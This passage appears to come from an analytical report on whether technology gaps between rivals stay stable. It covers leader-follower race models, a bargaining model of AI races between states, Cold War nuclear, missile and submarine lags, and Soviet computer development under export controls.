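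A gap can have a long-run average without being stable in the sense used for the rivalries in later sections. With p at 2 and q at 3, the rivals are level a third of the time and at least five steps apart 13 percent of the time. For the gap to hover around a size above zero, it has to tend to widen when it is small (p greater than q) and narrow when it is large (q greater than p). This can happen if copying becomes more productive as the follower falls further behind, or if the leader reduces its effort as its lead grows.

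### Models that assume a maximum gap

Some ladder models assume a maximum gap. Chen and Ming say the 2005 Aghion paper sets it at one step, and the 2001 paper implies a maximum through its restrictions on the long-run distribution of gaps. Chen and Ming also use a one-step maximum for their theoretical results, because it lets them solve the model without choosing specific formulas for profits and research costs.

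Chen and Ming limit the gap through what they call automatic catching up. If the leader innovates when the gap is at its maximum, the follower automatically moves up a step too. Because its profit depends only on the gap, the leader gains nothing from innovating at that point and has no reason to pay for research.

A limit of this kind can make any rivalry look bounded. Take p at 4 steps a year and q at 3, so that without a limit the gap would grow by about one step a year:

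| Assumed maximum gap | Long-run average gap |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.6 steps |
| 5 steps | 3.3 steps |
| 10 steps | 7.5 steps |
| No maximum | none |

The averages here mostly reflect the chosen maximum. The one-step models may still be useful for studying how competition affects innovation, but they don't prove that gaps stay bounded.

Chen and Ming offer several reasons for assuming a maximum gap. One is that a distant follower can copy technology whose patents have expired. This is plausible in some industries, but it needs its own evidence. They also suggest that a new firm one step ahead of the follower might replace it. Then the gap between the leader and the second firm stays bounded, but the original follower has left the race. Their third reason is that very distant firms no longer compete in the same market, as happened with horse-drawn vehicles and cars. That explains why economists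 might leave large gaps out of a model, but it doesn't show that large gaps don't occur.

The firms' choices can also limit the gap. Chen and Ming cite a 2016 model by Michael Ludkovski and Ronnie Sircar in which even the first unit of research has a cost, so firms stop investing at some point. This is a better argument for a limit than assuming one. But if both firms have stopped, the gap stays constant only because neither is making progress.

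### Discouraged followers

Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022) allowed the gap between the two firms to grow without limit and asked how interest rates affect it. Low rates make future profits more valuable today: a permanent profit of 1 a year is worth 20 at an interest rate of 5 percent and 100 at 1 percent. Both firms therefore invest more when rates fall, but the leader increases its investment by more because it wants to avoid close competition. The follower expects this and is less willing to try to catch up.

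Equitable Growth's *Low interest rates can dampen competition and hurt productivity growth* explains that a wider gap further discourages the follower. The market becomes more monopolistic, and productivity growth can eventually fall. The main assumption is that each firm chooses its investment according to the current gap, and that the leader can make trying to catch up unattractive.

Discouragement can produce a gap that looks stable for years and then keeps growing. Suppose p stays at 2 steps a year, while q is 3 as long as the gap is four steps or less and drops to 1 once it reaches five. Rivals that start level will take about 15 years on average to reach a gap of five steps. Once they do, there is a one in two chance that the gap never returns to four. An observer who saw only the first ten years might conclude that something was limiting the gap, even though it will eventually grow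 without limit.

The original study's timing is less reliable than its mechanism. In *A Comment on: “Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth”*, Chikis, Goldberg and López‐Salido (2023) identified a time-scale error and an omission in the study's quantitative analysis of how the economy adjusts after rates change. The study's simple introductory example also assumes that a leader who gets two steps ahead cannot lose that lead, since the proof in Liu and colleagues' *Supplement to “Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth”* values it as a permanent stream of profit. The example illustrates the incentives but provides no evidence that real two-step leads last.

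### Experiments and evidence from firms

Laboratory experiments with controlled payoffs can test how people respond to a lead. In *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) found that most versions of their race moved toward entrenched leadership, with investment highest when the rivals were close. A model in which players make mistakes could explain this pattern. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) varied the players' starting positions and distance from the target, and found that tied players made the most effort on average.

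Both experiments support the Harris and Vickers prediction that effort rises as the gap narrows. They are weaker evidence about real technologies, because the experimenters decided what a lead was worth and how players could catch up, and a firm or government may face different incentives.

Some evidence from industry suggests that distance from the technological frontier discourages innovation. Chen and Ming cite a 2009 study by Aghion and co-authors, which found that firms close to the frontier responded to the arrival of foreign competitors by innovating more, while those far from it innovated less. The study bears directly on the models because it compares firms by their distance from the frontier.

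Chen and Ming's test covers American manufacturing firms from 1970 to 2010. When an industry's profits fell unusually low, the firms that had been most research-intensive raised their research intensity, and those that had been least research-intensive cut theirs. In their simulation, a 20 percent fall in profits widens the technology gap for a time before it narrows again. However, they rank firms by research spending, which is only a rough guide to who leads, and they assume a maximum gap in the simulation.

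A follower can overtake the leader in an individual race. By Doraszelski's account, Celera Genomics started behind the publicly funded Human Genome Project and finished a draft of the genome before it in 2000. He argued that existing race models could not explain this because, in those models, either past research had no strategic role or the follower gave way. This single case shows that followers sometimes fight back, but not how often.

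### When the gap decides whether rivals can agree

Rivals might also agree not to race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft posted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, modelled such a deal between two states developing AI. Each state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but can also cause accidents that harm both states. Any discovery at the frontier might turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser.

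Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays at its initial size. If either side breaks the deal, both return permanently to their non-cooperative strategies. The leader is guaranteed to win, and the follower gets a growing stock of technology without having to develop it. Expected accidents fall by half compared with a race in which both do research.

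Stafford and Trager found that when ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a deal is easiest if the follower is so far behind that it has little chance of winning. A distant follower then either accepts a deal or gives up without one. When those benefits are moderate and the stakes of transformative AI are high, a deal may be possible only within a middle range of gaps, which they call the Goldilocks effect. If the benefits are too high, no deal is possible at any gap.

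In their main example, each state has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in any period in which it does research, and each frontier discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative:

| Initial gap | Would the follower cooperate? | Would the leader cooperate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Deal possible |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

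A deal is workable when the follower is two discoveries behind, which is a time lag of five periods at the leader's average pace. A follower that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one that is three or more behind is too weak a threat for a deal to be worthwhile.

Reducing the stakes removes the middle range in this example. Stafford and Trager cut the loser's cost per period from 4 to 1 and left everything else unchanged. The follower would now cooperate at any gap, but the leader would never cooperate, because losing the race would no longer harm it enough.

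The leader could pay the follower not to race instead of sharing technology, but then the gap would grow. Once the follower was too far behind to threaten a race, the leader could stop paying. A follower that expected this would resume racing before that point, so the leader might refuse to start paying. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the follower close enough to resume the race. Payment deals still work for some parameter values, including some for which sharing doesn't.

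Stafford and Trager also found cases in which a sharing deal holds even if the follower can do research in secret, and others in which it holds even if the leader can hide its discoveries. These deals exist only for some parameter values, and the general conditions for the Goldilocks effect rest partly on numerical calculations. The gap of two discoveries comes from one set of assumed values, so it can't be converted into months or years for real AI developers.

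Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons technology to other states. Several states that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade objected, and the final treaty added promises of access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager argue that these states were close enough to a bomb to have bargaining power, but not so close that they preferred to keep pursuing one.

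Stafford and Trager cite a challenge to this reading from Swango (2014), who argued that when the United States ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had not committed itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. They reply that the promise of assistance was still essential to winning support for the treaty. The negotiations fit their account of why both sides might accept a bargain, but one treaty isn't enough to show that a smaller or larger gap would have prevented a bargain.

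## Nuclear weapons, missiles and quiet submarines, 1945–1990

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons and in the missiles and submarines that carried them. After one side got a new kind of weapon, the other usually had it within five years, and neither was always first. The American lead in quiet submarines lasted much longer.

### First dates

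The table compares when each side reached seven milestones. A two-stage hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a separate fusion stage. A multiple-warhead missile can send each warhead to a different target.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in months | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 | United States |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | November 1952 | November 1955 | 37 | United States |
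| Intercontinental missile, first long-range test | November 1958 | August 1957 | 15 | Soviet Union |
| Intercontinental missile, in service | September 1959 | January 1960 | 4 | United States |
| Satellite in orbit | January 1958 | October 1957 | 4 | Soviet Union |
| Nuclear submarine on patrol with 16 missiles it can fire underwater | November 1960 | 1968 | about 90 | United States |
| Multiple-warhead missile, in service | 1970 | 1975 | about 60 | United States |

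The two rows for the intercontinental missile have different leaders because the Soviet Union flew one first but the United States put one into service first. Similarly, the Soviet Union launched a ballistic missile from a submarine in 1955, almost five years before the United States did, but its early missile submarines had to surface to fire. By the mid-1960s some of its nuclear submarines could fire underwater, but they carried only three missiles each, compared with 16 on the American ones. The Soviet Union did not put a comparable submarine on patrol until 1968, more than seven years after the United States. Counting the three-missile submarines would roughly halve that lag.

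The length of the hydrogen bomb lag also depends on which tests count as hydrogen bombs. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a Soviet bomb tested in 1953 used fusion but got most of its power from fission. Counting that test would cut the lag from 37 months to nine. But the American device of 1952 was far too large for any aircraft to carry. The Soviet Union was the first to test a hydrogen bomb by dropping it from a bomber, in 1955. The United States did not do so until 1956, although it had built hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry by 1954.

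The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compared six of these races and put the gaps at roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years were typical of strategically important technologies. His figures mostly agree with the table above, with some differences:

- For the hydrogen bomb, his table gives the Soviet date as 1953, but his gap of 36 months only fits the test of 1955.
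- For the intercontinental missile, he compares dates of service, so the United States comes first.
- His one-month gap is for human spaceflight. It compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth in April 1961 with Alan Shepard's short flight into space and back in May. The first American orbit came in February 1962, which makes the gap ten months.
- He leaves out missile submarines, which have the longest lag in the table above.

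Bostrom's six races also include only races that both superpowers finished. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, but the Soviet Union abandoned its own attempt in the 1970s after four failed launches of its Moon rocket, so that race has no lag to include in an average. Other countries had much longer lags than the superpowers. By Bostrom's dates, China tested a fission bomb 19 years after the United States and a hydrogen bomb 15 years after it.

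These first dates do not form a stable gap. The lead changed hands in the late 1950s, and its size ranged from 15 months for the Soviet Union to more than seven years for the United States. Each lag was also in a different technology and ended when the second country succeeded.

### Why the Soviet bomb took only four more years

Most of the Soviet Union's 49-month lag in testing a fission bomb came from a later start. Ord dates the major American commitment to September 1942, when the Manhattan Project got a new head and top priority. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its own project after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. From those dates, the Americans took 34 months to test a bomb and the Soviets took 48, so about 35 months of the lag came from starting later and 14 from taking longer. The split is approximate because a small Soviet team had been working on the problem since 1943.

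Soviet spies shortened the work by supplying an estimated 10,000 typed pages. The most important source, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1944 and in October 1945 passed on a detailed description of the implosion bomb, which squeezes plutonium with shaped explosives. Ord reports that estimates of the time saved usually range from one to two years, so without espionage the lag would probably have been five or six years.

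Some of the stolen information was useful mainly because Soviet physicists could work out the rest. They had considered only reactors in which the uranium was mixed evenly with the material that slows the neutrons, and had calculated that these would need enriched uranium, which was extremely hard to make. In 1943 they learned from espionage that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium, and almost immediately found the better arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice. A team with less absorptive capacity could have learned little from the same information.

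Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb was possible. Until then, a government that funded a bomb project risked spending enormous sums and getting nothing, and early cost estimates were little help. In 1941 a British committee put the cost of a plant for uranium bombs at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

Knowing that the bomb worked was not enough by itself. Britain knew this too, and British scientists had helped build the bomb at Los Alamos, but Britain did not test its own until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The difference probably had more to do with resources and priority than with knowledge. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and used about 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. In 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet project employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in mining.

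The United States and Britain also tried to slow the Soviet Union by controlling the supply of uranium. By the end of the war they held about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. The head of the Soviet project said that uranium captured in Germany gave it its first plutonium reactor about a year sooner. Low-grade ore was too common for the restriction to work for long.

### Why the monopoly did not become lasting control

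In 1945 the United States was the only nuclear power, but it had just two bombs at the end of that year, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. A crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble each one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 an American military committee concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

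The United States could have built bombs faster and threatened to destroy any rival programme. Bostrom notes that Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated threatening or launching a first strike. American leaders did not choose that course. Bostrom argues that the moral, economic, political and human consequences of trying to conquer the world by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkable, even while the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons.

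In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its nuclear monopoly and an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology. The great powers would have lost their UN Security Council vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted.

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did, and a large lead is less useful to a leader that does not know when it will end. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA estimated that the test would most likely happen in mid-1953.

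### Warheads and secure retaliation

The gap in warhead numbers changed differently from the gap in inventions. The American totals below are official figures, declassified in 2010. The Soviet totals are estimates by the independent researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, and the 1990 estimate is especially uncertain.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Performance ratio | Level difference | Soviet time lag |
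|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 | 60 | 295 | 4 years |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 | 12 | 17,000 | 6 years |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 | 2.2 | 14,400 | 11 years |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,000 | 0.8 | −5,900 | none |
| 1990 | 21,400 | about 35,000 | 0.6 | about −14,000 | none |

Between 1950 and 1970 the ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from 60 to about 2, so by that measure the Soviet Union was catching up quickly. Over the same period its time lag grew from four years to eleven. The two measures diverge because the American stockpile grew very rapidly in the 1950s and then levelled off. The Soviet Union had about as many warheads in 1970 as the United States had in 1959, but the American total had only roughly doubled in those eleven years.

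None of the three measures shows a stable gap. The Soviet Union passed the United States in quantity in the late 1970s, so this is a case of closing followed by leapfrogging. In the same period, the United States was years ahead in introducing submarine missiles and multiple warheads. A follower can therefore overtake the leader in quantity while still being well behind in introducing new types of weapon.

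By then, extra warheads also added less to either side's capabilities. After a surprise attack, each could expect to have enough weapons left to destroy the other. Missile submarines contributed a great deal to this ability, called secure retaliation, because an attacker could not destroy submarines it could not find. In the 1960s the US Defense Department calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would destroy 76 percent of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy 77 percent.

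Some technical gaps still mattered, particularly those that threatened a side's ability to retaliate. One missile with several accurate warheads could destroy several missiles in their silos, giving each side a reason to strike first in a crisis. A side that could track the other's missile submarines could in principle sink them before they fired.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. It had been the first to fly one and the first to launch a satellite, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961. This supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

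The United States was ahead in the missile gap. By September 1961, partly because of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union probably had only four operational missiles, at its one northern base, Plesetsk, while the United States had about 40.

It was a mistake to infer the size of the Soviet missile force from the date of its first test. The Soviet rocket was big because its designers had planned it for a heavy early warhead. Its size made it excellent for launching satellites, but it was expensive, slow to prepare and easy to attack on its launch pad, so the Soviet Union built very few and waited for a better design.

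American analysts had made a similar mistake about bombers in the mid-1950s. They predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, but the Soviet Union built only 93 of the type that alarmed them most. In both cases the United States greatly expanded its own forces in response, so the mistake helped widen a lead it already had. In the models of the previous section, rivals know how far apart they are, but here the United States worked hard partly because it thought it was behind.

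### The long American lead in quiet submarines

Radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater, so navies find submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propellers without revealing the listener's position. A quieter submarine is harder to detect, and its own sonar works better because the submarine's noise interferes with it less.

From about 1960, the United States operated quiet nuclear submarines and a network of listening devices on the seabed. The first Soviet nuclear submarines were so loud that in 1962 a listening station near Barbados picked up one passing between Greenland and Britain, thousands of kilometres away. American submarines later followed Soviet missile submarines undetected, sometimes for an entire patrol.

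A second generation of Soviet submarines began entering service in 1968, but they were still easy to hear. By some measures, the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s. Soviet submarines about as quiet as earlier American ones did not appear until the late 1970s, a lag of 15 years or more.

This lead came from many small engineering changes rather than one great secret. Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in the technology. Engineers had gone through the machinery piece by piece, changing how they mounted pumps and turbines and finding out how vibration reached the water. They could do this because the Navy constantly measured its own submarines. The Navy tried to find them with its listening network while its designers tried to defeat the network, so both detection and quieting improved without waiting for the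 Soviet Union. This work probably produced a good deal of tacit knowledge.

Mistaken fears also led the United States to keep improving its weapons. In 1970 the Soviet Union introduced a very fast submarine, the Alfa, which US analysts thought could dive to more than 2,000 feet. The US Navy spent heavily on better torpedoes to catch it. The Alfa's actual limit was about 1,100 feet, and the Soviet Union deployed only six. But the improved torpedoes also worked against the Soviet Union's more numerous other submarines.

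For a time, the gap mattered less, although the Soviet Union had not closed it. From 1973 it deployed submarine missiles with ranges of roughly 3,500 to 5,000 miles. Submarines carrying them could hit American targets from Arctic waters near home and no longer had to pass the American listening barriers. They were still noisy but much harder for American forces to reach.

### Why the lead narrowed

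Soviet submarines became much quieter with the Victor III class of the late 1970s and the Akula class of the mid-1980s. The National Academies' *Tactical Oceanography Symposium* attributed the change to "straightforward, but costly" engineering, which the Soviet Union applied once it understood why American detection was so effective. Accounts differ on how much outside help contributed.

The Soviet Union had help from a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling secrets in the late 1960s and was arrested in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), Walker and his associate Jerry Whitworth had access to code machines and their keys, messages to and from missile submarines, and reports on how well American tactics worked against Soviet submarines. *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine*, in The National Interest, says some naval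 circles supposedly called the Victor III the "Walker submarine" because they assumed it owed something to his spying.

Walker's material could have shown Soviet commanders that the Americans were tracking their submarines and that noise was the reason. That would have been a strong argument for spending more on quieting. Communications material is much less likely to have explained how to build a quiet gearbox or isolate a turbine from the hull. About ten years passed between his first deliveries and the Victor III, long enough for a design programme to respond to such a warning, but the timing would also fit a Soviet decision made for other reasons.

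The other source was machine tools. Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for shaping large propellers, in breach of Western export controls. The National Interest's *Russia's Akula-Class Submarines Were Stealth Sharks (Thanks to Japan)* links these machines to the Akula's quietness. A well-shaped propeller can turn faster before it produces bubbles, which are noisy when they collapse.

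The machines probably don't deserve most of the credit, because the first of them arrived in the early 1980s, after the Victor III had entered service. According to Jalopnik's *How The Soviet Akula Changed Submarine Warfare*, designers had begun work on the next generation while the Americans still had their full acoustic advantage. The machines may have improved the Akula's propellers, and those fitted later to other submarines, but they cannot have started the trend.

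The National Academies described the new Soviet submarines as quieter than their predecessors when moving slowly. A propeller produces few bubbles at low speed, so much of that improvement probably came from quieter machinery, which milling machines for propellers would not have provided. The evidence suggests that most of the quieting came from Soviet engineering, while Walker helped make quieting a priority and the imported machines helped with the propellers.

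The newest Soviet submarines improved faster than the fleet as a whole. In 1989 the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* counted only about 30 modern Soviet attack submarines, including the Victor III and the Akula. Older, louder submarines still made up a large part of the force, so the gap between the Soviet and U.S. fleets closed more slowly than the gap between their best submarines.

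The American lead counts as a stable gap from about 1960 to the late 1970s if the measure is which side could follow the other undetected. Noise levels remain largely secret, so nobody outside the two navies can say how much the gap varied in decibels. The gap narrowed from the late 1970s, and in the mid-1990s US naval intelligence judged the newest Russian submarines quieter at low speed than the best American ones then in service. The United States regained a clear lead when the Seawolf class arrived in 1997, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russian naval spending had fallen sharply, so the recovery is poor evidence that the gap tended to return to a stable size.

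## Soviet computers, 1950–1990

The Soviet Union designed its own fast computers in the 1950s and 1960s, then decided to copy IBM for most of its large general-purpose machines. Its best computer was about three years behind the American leader in 1967 and at least ten years behind by the mid-1980s. The lag was steadier for the IBM copies, which came out seven to eight years after the originals in two successive generations.

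### Matched machines

Sergei Lebedev, who directed the Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow from 1953 to 1973, led the design of the best-known early Soviet computers. Wolcott reconstructed their history in *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993), partly from interviews with the engineers. Lebedev's BESM, completed in 1952, performed about 1,000 operations a second. His BESM-6, which passed its official tests in 1967, performed a million. By Wolcott's account, the only faster computer was the CDC 6600, released by the American firm Control Data in 1964, which performed three million.

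Two lines of machines followed. The ES series, or Ryad, copied IBM's mainframes, the large computers that companies and ministries used for general work. The Moscow institute designed the Elbrus machines itself, for the most demanding military and scientific work. The table combines Wolcott's figures with those in the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment since declassified. Each ratio compares the two machines in its row, which date from different years.

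| Soviet machine | American machine | Time lag | Performance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BESM-6 (1967) | CDC 6600 (1964) | about 3 years | 3 |
| ES, first generation | IBM System/360 | 7–8 years | matched by function |
| ES, second generation | IBM System/370 | 7–8 years | matched by function |
| Elbrus-1, ten processors (1980) | CDC 7600 (1969) | about 11 years | roughly 1 |
| Elbrus-2, ten processors (1986) | Cray-1 (1976) | at least 10 years | 1.7 |

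The Elbrus rows overstate the speed of the Soviet machines because they add up the speeds of ten processors. In 1982 one of the CIA's sources knew of no Elbrus-1 with more than two processors, and nearly all had only one. A single-processor Elbrus-1 performed about 1.5 million operations a second, only about 50 percent more than the BESM-6 of 1967.

Tests of single processors are a better measure of the gap in the 1980s. On a standard set of 24 short scientific programs, an Elbrus-2 processor averaged 2.7 million calculations a second and a processor of the American Cray X-MP averaged 15.3 million, a ratio of 5.7. The Cray's clock was about five times as fast, so the Computer History Museum considers the two machines about equal after adjusting for clock speed. This suggests that slow components caused most of the gap.

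The Cray's peak speed was 22 times that of the Elbrus-2. When processing long lists of numbers, the Cray could start each calculation before the previous one had finished. The Elbrus designers had done most of the basic design by 1973, three years before the Cray-1 showed how well this method worked. Development took another decade, so the design was outdated by the time the Elbrus-2 entered production.

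### Whether the lag grew

The lag in the fastest machines grew, partly because Soviet progress slowed. Between the BESM and the BESM-6, top Soviet speeds rose a thousandfold in 15 years, doubling about every 1.5 years. Over the next 19 years, up to the ten-processor Elbrus-2, they doubled only about every 2.7 years. The speed ratings aren't strictly comparable, but that could hardly explain such a large slowdown.

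For other technologies, the CIA estimated the lag in late 1984 from the dates when each side first delivered equivalent products:

| Technology | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5–10 years |
| Fast magnetic disks | about 10 years |

These figures mostly leave out products for which the Soviet Union had no equivalent yet. In 1978, for example, the American company DEC introduced the VAX, a 32-bit minicomputer more powerful than the 16-bit machines in the table. The CIA expected a Soviet version by the end of 1985. The lag in this newer class was already about six years and still growing, although the latest Soviet copies of older DEC machines had followed the originals more quickly.

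Measuring the lag by first deliveries also leaves out quality and quantity. To account for these and for value for money, the CIA added about four years to the mainframe lag, bringing it to 11 or 12 years. It expected the American lead in all major computer technologies to grow by one to three years by 1986. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* gives Western experts' general estimate of the lag as five to ten years or more, a range too wide to test that forecast.

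Measured by date of first delivery, the Soviet lag in mainframes fits the definition of a stable gap, though the evidence covers only two generations. The lag in the fastest machines more than tripled, so it does not fit the definition.

### The decision to copy IBM

It's unclear when the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision almost ten years earlier. The official history dated the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed a cooperation agreement with five East European allies. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* dates the project's first announcement to 1967.

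The explanation for the lag depends on when serious Soviet work began. IBM began delivering the System/360 in 1965. If serious Soviet work started only after the 1969 agreement, more than half of the seven to eight years had already passed. If it started soon after the leak, Soviet engineers needed most of that time to develop the machines and get them into production.

Copying gave Soviet designers a proven design to work toward and a large supply of software. The CIA called it a low-risk decision that avoided much of the cost of research and most of the cost of writing programs. A team needed one to four years to reverse-engineer an American microprocessor, but even a novice could duplicate a program almost immediately. By the mid-1980s, the Soviet bloc was using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. Lebedev, by contrast, had put speed ahead of compatibility and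 expected users to rewrite their programs for each new machine.

A shared design also let the allies divide the work. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) called the series backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable economic importance. But copying didn't always bring these benefits. Two Soviet minicomputers modelled on a Hewlett-Packard machine could not run Hewlett-Packard's software.

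This strategy inevitably caused delays because Soviet engineers had to wait for IBM to release a machine, then find a way to build it from Soviet parts. One of the first ES models, the ES-1060, overheated and had to be moved to the second generation.

Copying also took resources from original design. V. A. Melnikov, chief engineer of the BESM-6, went on to work on a successor, the BESM-10. The ministry in charge was retooling its factories for the ES series and lacked the capacity to produce both the BESM-10 and Elbrus. According to Wolcott, it chose Elbrus mainly because that project's leader had more high-level political support. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* describes the wider political and personal struggles over the ES programme.

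The loss was only partial, since several groups that disliked copying began new designs in the late 1970s. The Elbrus machines were not copies of any American computer, yet their lag was longer than that of the ES series. Copying therefore can't fully explain the Soviet lag, although Elbrus also had the harder task of competing with the world's fastest computers.

### Why Soviet computers fell behind

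Poor components caused some of the worst delays. Switching an early Elbrus-2 processor on and off tended to break its chips, which by one estimate added 12 to 18 months to debugging. In official tests in 1985, a processor averaged 92 hours between failures, compared with hundreds or thousands for a Cray. The electronics ministry could usually make a few good prototype chips but struggled to mass-produce reliable ones.

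Factories had little reason to accept new designs. The state often set their targets in units produced, so retooling could make them miss those targets, and quality mattered less than quantity. Many parts had only one supplier. To get a factory to cooperate, the institute's director might have to negotiate with every level of management up to the minister, and sometimes with the Central Committee of the Communist Party.

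The Soviet Union also had few computer users, especially outside the military. In 1983 companies in the non-communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. American manufacturers said high volume helped them find faults in their production, so low Soviet output probably slowed learning. Soviet officials also worried that computers would weaken their control over information.

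Civilian scientists had used the BESM-6 widely, but most Elbrus-2 machines went to restricted sites such as weapons laboratories. The industry served other customers poorly. The Estonian Academy of Sciences, for example, expected an Elbrus-1 by the end of 1980 but did not have it running until 1986.

Elbrus designers could not rely on existing suppliers. They needed new cables, power supplies, cooling systems, connectors and circuit boards all at once, from hundreds of enterprises. Disk drives remained a weak point. Even the largest drives that the Soviet bloc mass-produced in the mid-1980s transferred data at less than a third of the rate the Elbrus-2's fast data channels could handle.

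### What a larger budget could have cured

More money would probably have helped most by filling the gaps left by missing suppliers. The institute's projects already cost more than 100 million roubles a year, of which 70 to 75 percent went to developing supporting technologies elsewhere. Extra money could have paid for second suppliers, better disks and perhaps enough factory capacity to build the BESM-10 as well as Elbrus.

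Buying new equipment did not guarantee that it would work well, however. The Soviet Union bought a complete factory from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetically coated wires, and took it over in Yerevan in December 1976. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5 percent of its capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to low-quality Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making this type of memory in 1976, the same year it handed over the factory.

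A larger budget would not have changed the factories' incentives or opened secret installations to more users. Giving a project high priority was not enough either, because doing so often delayed others. *Scientific Computing In The Soviet Union* (Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott) notes that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called supercomputers a "top priority". Yet by 1992 Soviet factories had made just over 200 Elbrus-2 processors, with a combined peak speed equal to about nine Cray X-MP processors.

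Some Soviet projects did better because they were better organised. The designers of another computer, the PS-2000, used existing components and worked closely with the factory that built it. The PS-2000 was much less versatile than Elbrus, but Wolcott counts it among the most successful Soviet high-performance computers, judged by development time and number installed.

### CoCom and the Bucy report

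The United States and its allies also restricted what the Soviet Union could buy. They worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland. Members agreed on a list of strategic goods, and each enforced it under its own laws. Some of those laws covered products but not technical data. Toshiba and Kongsberg broke CoCom's rules when they sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers.

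The Bucy report, formally the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), set preserving American lead time as the aim of such controls. The task force behind it, chaired by the Texas Instruments executive Fred Bucy, judged lead time by comparing the American position with a rival's current manufacturing practice and speed of progress.

The task force wanted the United States to focus less on controlling most finished products and more on protecting design and manufacturing know-how. It ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, with complete factories and licences that included extensive teaching near the top and ordinary product sales near the bottom. It concluded that reverse engineering rarely revealed current manufacturing methods. The ES series is consistent with this, because Soviet engineers made working copies but took years to do so.

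The task force called lead time "extremely perishable". When two countries were improving the same technology in small steps, it expected the follower to narrow the gap, because the follower benefited from diffusion as well as its own work. Controls could only delay this. It considered a breakthrough easier to protect, because few people understood it at first.

This reasoning is similar to that behind the copying models, but Soviet computers did not catch up as it implied. The task force assumed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had the skilled people, parts and equipment to absorb imported technology. The experience of Elbrus and the Yerevan factory suggests that it overestimated their ability to do so, at least in computing.

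### How much the controls added

Wolcott argues that security policies on both sides forced Soviet designers to depend on inadequate domestic industries. With free access to Western chips and disks, they could have avoided some of their worst problems. But the Soviet military often refused to rely on Western systems for critical work, so some of this isolation would have continued without CoCom's export controls.

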